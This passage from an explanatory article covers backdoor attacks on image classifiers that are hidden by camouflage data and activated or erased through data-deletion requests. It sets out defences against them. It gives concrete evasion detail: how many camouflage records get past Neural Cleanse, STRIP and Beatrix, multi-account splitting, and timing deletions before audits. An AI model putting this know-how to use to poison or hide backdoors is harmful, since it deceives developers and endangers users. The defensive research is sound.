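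The attacker could use fewer camouflage records, but the backdoor would then be easier to detect. With one camouflage record for each poisoned one, the patch on CIFAR-10 still worked 63 per cent of the time, and Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly index of 2.12, just above its threshold of 2. With three, the index fell to 1.77, so Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor, as did a second detector, STRIP. A third, Beatrix, missed it only with four camouflage records for each poisoned one. To get past all three detectors, an attacker would have to supply nearly 5 per cent of the training set. A limit on each contributor's share would make scanning before release more effective, because an attacker who stayed under the limit could supply fewer camouflage records.

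Other attacks need far fewer records. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used 300 poisoned and 100 camouflage records, or 0.8 per cent of the training set. The largest share they used was 2.5 per cent, for traffic signs. They needed 15 to 20 records to make the network mislabel only one chosen picture and its close variants. The attack in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* uses about 4 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent per contributor would rule out all four attacks in the table but none of these.

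An attacker can also get around a limit by opening several accounts. Suppose 1,000 honest people each supplied 50 of the 50,000 clean pictures. To look like an average contributor, the attacker would need 60 accounts for the patch and 600 for the warping, but only eight for the CIFAR-10 attack by Zhang and colleagues. No experiment seems to have tested how well this works. Splitting the contribution would hide its size, but the developer might still notice 60 new accounts that share a device, network address or payment method, and could treat them as one source. Eight accounts would be much harder to spot. On the open web, the developer may have no way to tell that two sites have the same owner.

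### Before release

A developer who knows who supplied each record could test deletions before anyone requests them. They would remove one contributor's records, retrain the model, scan it for a backdoor, and repeat this for every contributor. But the attacker may have several accounts, so the developer would also have to try removing groups of contributors. The table shows how many models that takes for 1,000 contributors, and how long it would take at one hour per model.

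| Contributors removed together | Models to train and scan | Time at one hour per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42 days |
| 2 | 499,500 | 57 years |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | About 19,000 years |

Chip testers face the same explosion when they consider triggers made from two, three or four signals.

Removing contributors one at a time would miss the simplest form of the attack. If one account supplied both the poisoned records and the camouflage, removing it removes both, and the retrained model is clean. To activate the backdoor, the developer would have to remove the right subset of that account's records, and even 50 records have more than 10<sup>15</sup> subsets. Single removals also fail if the attacker spreads the camouflage over ten accounts. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the first tenth of their camouflage records on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose only from 0.45 to 0.76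 per cent. The method works best against an attacker who puts all the poisoned records in one account and all the camouflage in another.

MERO's approach could reduce the work, because one large removal can cover many combinations of contributors, just as one MERO test pattern can set off many possible triggers. Suppose the developer leaves out each contributor with a probability of one half. If the attacker has one account for poison and one for camouflage, each resulting model has a one in four chance of keeping the poison but losing the camouflage. Sixteen such models would give a 99 per cent chance of activating the backdoor in at least one of them. The same chance would take 72 models with three camouflage accounts, and more than 9,000 with ten.

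This calculation has not been tested as a defence. The scanner would still have to recognise the active backdoor, and models trained on half the data would be less accurate, which might cause false alarms. The method wouldn't help against an attacker with a single account, because leaving out a random half of that account's records would remove about half of both the poison and the camouflage, so their ratio would stay the same.

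The developer could also avoid retraining by estimating the effect of each deletion with an influence function, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss around the model's current weights. But when Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69 per cent. On a larger model trained on ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. They explain that poisoning is a group effect, so each record's contribution is small and hard to measure.

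A dormant backdoor is probably an even harder case, because it responds so unevenly to deletions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the first tenth of the deletions raised the attack success rate by 0.31 points. A developer who multiplied that rise by ten would predict a final rate below 4 per cent, but the actual rate was 78 per cent. Influence functions usually measure the loss, which may change more smoothly than the success rate, but the developer would still need a triggered input to measure it on. An attacker has one, so the UBA-Inf attack can use influence functions to design camouflage records.

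Another approach is to limit the effect of any deletion. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes methods that certify a "budget" of deletions within which a model stays robust. With such a guarantee, a developer would not have to test every combination of deletions and could retest the model when the total approached the budget. However, the survey mentions no test of these methods on dormant backdoors.

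Dividing the training set can also limit an attacker's influence. Zhang and colleagues split the records at random among nine sub-models that voted on each answer. Their attack on CIFAR-10 then needed 2,500 records instead of 400. A developer who knows who contributed each record could instead keep each contributor's records together in one piece. An attacker with one account could then affect only one vote in nine, before or after the deletion. If the attacker used separate accounts for poison and camouflage, the two sets of records would probably end up in different pieces, and the backdoor would already be active in one sub-model when the developer scanned it. To win the vote, the attacker would need accounts in at least five pieces.

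Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against dormant backdoors. Dividing the data also reduces accuracy. With nine sub-models, it fell from 87 to 78 per cent on CIFAR-10, but by less than one point on handwritten digits.

Repairing the model as a precaution has had limited success. Arazzi and colleagues tested I-BAU, which looks for changes to the input that affect the model too strongly and trains the model to ignore them. Across four datasets, it reduced their attack's success rate after unlearning from between 88 and 93 per cent to between 57 and 71 per cent. The other two defences they tried made little difference.

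### When someone asks for a deletion

Some attackers ask a developer to unlearn records it never trained on. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made tiny changes to training pictures and asked for the altered copies to be unlearned. With a common approximate unlearning method, this could reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.6 per cent. A developer can refuse such requests if it has a log of what it trained on.

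Comparing the submitted picture with stored ones is an unreliable way to check a deletion request. The developer can't insist on an exact match, because an honest person may send a copy that has been recompressed. *Unlearn and Burn* tested six measures of similarity, and none could keep out the malicious pictures without also rejecting many honest copies. Careful attackers changed their pictures less than ordinary JPEG compression changed the honest ones. A safer procedure is to find the closest stored picture and unlearn that instead. If contributors have accounts, the developer can let them choose from a list of their own uploads, so that no new picture enters the process.

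The developer can then also check that the person who wants a record deleted is the one who supplied it. This blocks attacks that depend on deleting other people's records. But checking that a record was in the training set may not be enough. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* tested two versions of the attack by Arazzi and colleagues. The original unlearns clean counterparts of the poisoned pictures, while the restricted version unlearns only records the network had trained on. With exact unlearning on CIFAR-10, the original had an attack success rate of 83 per cent and the restricted version 77 per cent.

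The main attack in that paper also passes the ownership check, because the attacker asks to delete only its own records. On CIFAR-10, the attack uses about 500 poisoned and 1,500 camouflage records, and deleting 250 of the camouflage records is enough to activate the backdoor.

Deleting even an honest contributor's records can do harm if an attacker chooses which ones to delete. *Unlearn and Burn* tested 3,000 random selections of ten genuine training images. The network's error rate on the remaining training data was 3.8 per cent after unlearning a typical selection and 30.9 per cent after unlearning the worst.

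The ownership check can also be too strict. Privacy laws protect the person the data describe, who may not have uploaded them. Someone in a stranger's photograph may have a good reason to want it deleted but no account that links them to it. The developer may violate the law if it refuses every such request, but if it accepts them, an attacker could pose as the person in the picture.

### Removing everything from the same contributor

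A developer could respond to any deletion request by removing all of that contributor's records. This should work completely against an attacker with one account if the unlearning is exact. The poisoned records would be removed along with the camouflage, leaving the model the developer would have trained without the attacker's data. This rule would also weaken the attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues that uses only honest records, since the attacker could no longer choose which ones to keep. These conclusions follow from the definition of exact unlearning, and no published experiment seems to have tested the rule.

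The attacker's obvious response is to put the poison in one account and the camouflage in another, but this is the arrangement a developer is most likely to find before release, either by removing 1,000 accounts one at a time or by removing a few random halves of the accounts. Together, the two controls would force the attacker to use more accounts, which costs more and leaves more evidence linking them.

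Removing all of a contributor's records whenever they ask to delete one would be wasteful. Most people who want one photograph deleted are not attackers, and the developer would lose the rest of their photographs for no reason. A contributor who had supplied a tenth of the dataset could damage the model by asking to delete a single record. With an approximate unlearning method, each extra record removed might also lower accuracy. The developer could instead apply the rule only to suspicious-looking requests, if it had a reliable way to recognise them.

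### Screening the requests

Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways to recognise camouflage records in a deletion request. Both use only the model's answers, so they are quick and do not require the trigger.

The first measures uncertainty. A well-trained network is usually confident about the records it learned from, but poisoned and camouflage records pull it in opposite directions, so it tends to be less sure about them. If the network gives class c a probability of p<sub>c</sub>, the measure, called Gini impurity, is

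1 − Σ p<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup>

The impurity is about 0.04 if the network gives a picture a 98 per cent probability of being a frog and a 2 per cent probability of being an airplane. It is 0.48 if the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent. The developer flags any record whose impurity is above a chosen threshold.

The second method works when the developer has trained several sub-models on separate pieces of the data. The developer measures each sub-model's confidence in the record's correct label, then calculates the standard deviation of these scores. Most sub-models should recognise an ordinary picture of a frog, even if they weren't trained on it. A camouflage record tends to get a high score only from the sub-model that was trained on it.

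The researchers tested both methods on equal numbers of camouflage records and randomly chosen clean ones. The table gives ROC-AUC scores before any deletions, for attacks triggered by a white square.

| Dataset | Uncertainty, one model | Uncertainty, five sub-models | Disagreement, five sub-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 |
| Clothing | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 |
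| Traffic signs | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 |

Uncertainty worked better against the attack on one chosen picture, with a perfect score in 12 of 20 tests on undivided data. Dividing the data makes the attack harder, but it also makes the attacker's requests harder to recognise.

The researchers did not report how many honest requests their methods would flag, and false flags could be the main problem in practice. Suppose a threshold catches 75 per cent of camouflage records and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, which is realistic for a score of 0.919. If the developer receives requests to delete 10,000 clean records and 100 camouflage records, it will flag 1,000 clean records and 75 camouflage records, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged records will be camouflage. The real figure might be lower, because people may be especially likely to ask for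 the removal of blurred, unusual or mislabelled pictures, which a network is also uncertain about.

Counting the flagged records across a whole request should help. At the same threshold, a typical honest request for 100 records would have about ten flagged, and the attacker's would have about 75. An attacker could avoid this check by making 100 small requests from different accounts, so this control, too, depends on knowing which accounts belong together.

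Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could either reject a suspicious request or carry it out and then scan the model. With so many false alarms, rejection would deny many people a deletion they may be entitled to, a problem that scanning avoids.

Attacks have also improved since 2023. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, the attacker designs camouflage records that a substitute network classifies correctly, which should make the real network less uncertain about them. The paper tests its attack against pruning and STRIP but not against request screening. In the attack by Arazzi and colleagues, the attacker asks the developer to unlearn only unaltered pictures, so a screen that looks for signs of tampering in the deleted records would find none. They believe that no defence can fully prevent an attack of this kind.

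The 2024 survey describes one other kind of screen. It compares the gradient of each record in a deletion request with the gradients of other records in its class, and ignores the request for any record that differs too much. This might work against the 2026 attack, whose camouflage records are designed to have gradients that oppose the trigger's effect, but there appears to be no published test. Alam and colleagues also suggested examining the requested records and the model's outputs, but did not test this. In 2025, Shafi K. P. and colleagues still considered the security of unlearning systems largely unexplored.

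### After the deletion

The safest policy is to treat the model as a new release after every deletion. The developer would unlearn the records in a private copy, scan it, and deploy it only if it passed. The backdoor would then be active during the scan, as scanners require. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack is by then an ordinary backdoor, so existing detectors should work on it.

The deletion request also identifies the records to remove, so the developer no longer has to guess. A chip tester has no such advantage, because nobody sends the tester a Trojan's trigger input shortly before using it.

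The old model can serve as a reference for the new one. Trigger inversion normally looks for a small pattern that makes one network give a suspicious label. With two networks, the developer could look for a pattern that works on the new one but not on the old one. If f<sub>0</sub> is the old network, f<sub>1</sub> the new one, x′ a picture x with the candidate trigger added, t the true label and y the suspicious one, the search would minimise

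ℓ(y, f<sub>1</sub>(x′)) + ℓ(t, f<sub>0</sub>(x′)) + λ·|m|

where ℓ is the loss and |m| the size of the trigger, as before. The new middle term is small only if the old network still gives the right answer. This could remove many false alarms, because a natural trigger, such as an airport camera's logo, would usually work on both networks. A dormant backdoor should stand out because it barely works on the first and works well on the second.

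This proposal needs testing. Nobody has shown that the old model is clean, so it is not a true golden reference. The comparison would miss a backdoor that was active in both models, and the developer would still need an ordinary scan to look for one. Approximate unlearning also changes the network in many ways unrelated to a backdoor. A developer could allow for this by unlearning the same number of random records in another copy and comparing all three. Some triggers would also be hard to find in any network. The one in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* is slightly different for every picture, so a search for a single fixed pattern might fail.

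If the scan finds a backdoor, the developer should not simply go back to the old model, because that would restore the influence of data that someone asked to have deleted. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* nevertheless lists such a rollback among the possible defences. Pruning is not a good solution either, because in the 2026 attack it removed the active backdoor only when it also seriously damaged benign accuracy.

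A better response is to complete the deletion and then look for the poisoned records, which must still be in the training set or the backdoor would not work. The developer now has a candidate trigger and can use the tracing method of Shan and colleagues to find the records that taught it to the network. Provenance records would show who supplied them and whether that person was connected to whoever requested the deletion. The request alone would not prove guilt, because other people's deletions might also have weakened the camouflage.

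### Deletions spread over time

An attacker can delete the camouflage gradually. When Zhang and colleagues did this in ten batches on CIFAR-10, no single batch raised the attack success rate by more than about 20 percentage points. With a hundred smaller batches, each increase might be too small to notice. The developer should therefore compare each new model with the original release as well as with the previous version.

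Scanning after every request would take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main practical obstacle to using existing detectors, especially for models with many classes. The developer can scan less often by combining requests. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which describes a system for proving that a developer has unlearned data correctly, notes that one round of unlearning can deal with requests from several people. A developer that handled 1,000 requests together each month would need only one monthly scan.

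If that scan found a backdoor, the developer could identify the request responsible by carrying out half of the requests in a test copy, scanning it, and repeating the process with whichever half activated the backdoor. Ten rounds would be enough to find one request among 1,000. The search could fail if the attacker had divided the camouflage among many requests, because carrying out only half of them might not activate the backdoor.

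After the first suspicious deletion, the developer could also find other training records that affect the network in a similar way, remove them all from a test copy and scan the copy. This might reveal the backdoor before the attacker finishes activating it. The method would depend on the camouflage records resembling one another, which an attacker would try to prevent, and nobody seems to have tested it.

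### Deadlines, logs and costs

A developer has limited time to investigate a deletion request. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation normally gives an organisation one month to respond, and up to two more if the requests are complex or numerous. California's law allows 45 days, which can be extended once by another 45. These deadlines leave plenty of time to retrain and scan a small image classifier but may not leave enough for a large language model. It is less clear how they apply to a trained model than to stored data.

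Many of the controls also require the developer to keep information about data it has deleted. To compare the current model with the original release, it must keep the original, which still carries the influence of the deleted records. Li and colleagues note that an attacker who can compare a model before and after unlearning may be able to reconstruct the deleted data. The comparison can also reveal more about people who never asked for a deletion.

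The risk depends on who has access. The 2024 survey reports that outsiders who can only query the model versions from before and after a deletion may be able to tell whether a particular record was deleted, while reconstructing the record can require the weights of both. The developer can make deletions harder to detect by releasing only the model's chosen label and not its confidence in every class. Storing old models securely and destroying them after a fixed period can reduce the risk of reconstruction.

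A log of deletions reveals less than an old model, but it isn't harmless. Suppose the developer keeps the account name, the date and a hash of each deleted picture. Nobody could reconstruct the picture from the hash, but anyone with the log and a copy of the picture could confirm that it was once in the dataset. Whether a developer may legally keep such a log, and for how long, depends on what it contains and why the developer needs it.

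Keeping some trace of deleted data can help protect privacy, because a developer that kept none could scrape the same picture again without noticing. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes cryptographic proofs that a developer has unlearned a record and has not put it back later.

Few developers may have faced these problems yet. In 2024, *Unlearn and Burn* judged the immediate risk from malicious requests to be low because companies had not widely deployed machine unlearning. But a developer without an unlearning system would need the same checks after routine retraining, which can also activate a dormant backdoor.

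### When deletion destroys the evidence

An attacker can also use deletion to hide a backdoor after exploiting it. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, call this a revocable backdoor. It is active from release. The attacker later asks the developer to unlearn some of the poisoned records, and the trigger largely stops working. The attacker could time the request to arrive just before an audit.

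Song and colleagues use a substitute network to train a program that generates the trigger, rewarding it for triggers that work well before unlearning and badly afterwards. All the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, because a request to delete mislabelled pictures might make the developer suspicious. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the backdoors worked about as well as other leading attacks, and unlearning greatly weakened or removed the backdoors.

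In this case, a scan after the deletion would be worse than no scan, because the new model would pass and the developer might conclude that nothing had been wrong. The rule of removing everything a contributor supplied would help the attacker further, because they could erase all the evidence by asking to delete one record.

Some evidence might survive without that rule. The attacker deletes only a small part of the poisoned records, since a large deletion could attract attention, and the rest stay in the training set. They would be difficult to find using the new model, because the trigger no longer works on it. But if the developer had kept the old model and a log of its inputs, an investigator could look for the input that caused the original misclassification and trace it to the remaining poisoned records. Exact unlearning might also spoil the attacker's plan, because a network retrained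 from scratch on the remaining poison might learn the trigger again. The examples Song and colleagues give of suitable unlearning methods are approximate.

The developer therefore has security reasons to keep the old model for a while and privacy reasons to destroy it. As a compromise, the developer could store it where only investigators could use it and delete it after a short, published period. The attacker could wait until that period had passed, but the backdoor would have to stay in the new model in the meantime, where it could be discovered.

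Even with good records, an investigator might mistake someone testing whether a company deletes their data for an attacker. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) recommends that people who care about privacy plant small backdoors. Each person adds a secret trigger to some of their records, gives those records a randomly chosen label, and later asks the company to delete them. If the trigger still works afterwards, the company probably did not delete the records. In a provenance log, this person would look much like an attacker with a revocable backdoor, because both planted a trigger, checked that it worked and then asked for the records to be deleted. To tell them apart, the investigator would need to know what each did with the trigger while it worked.
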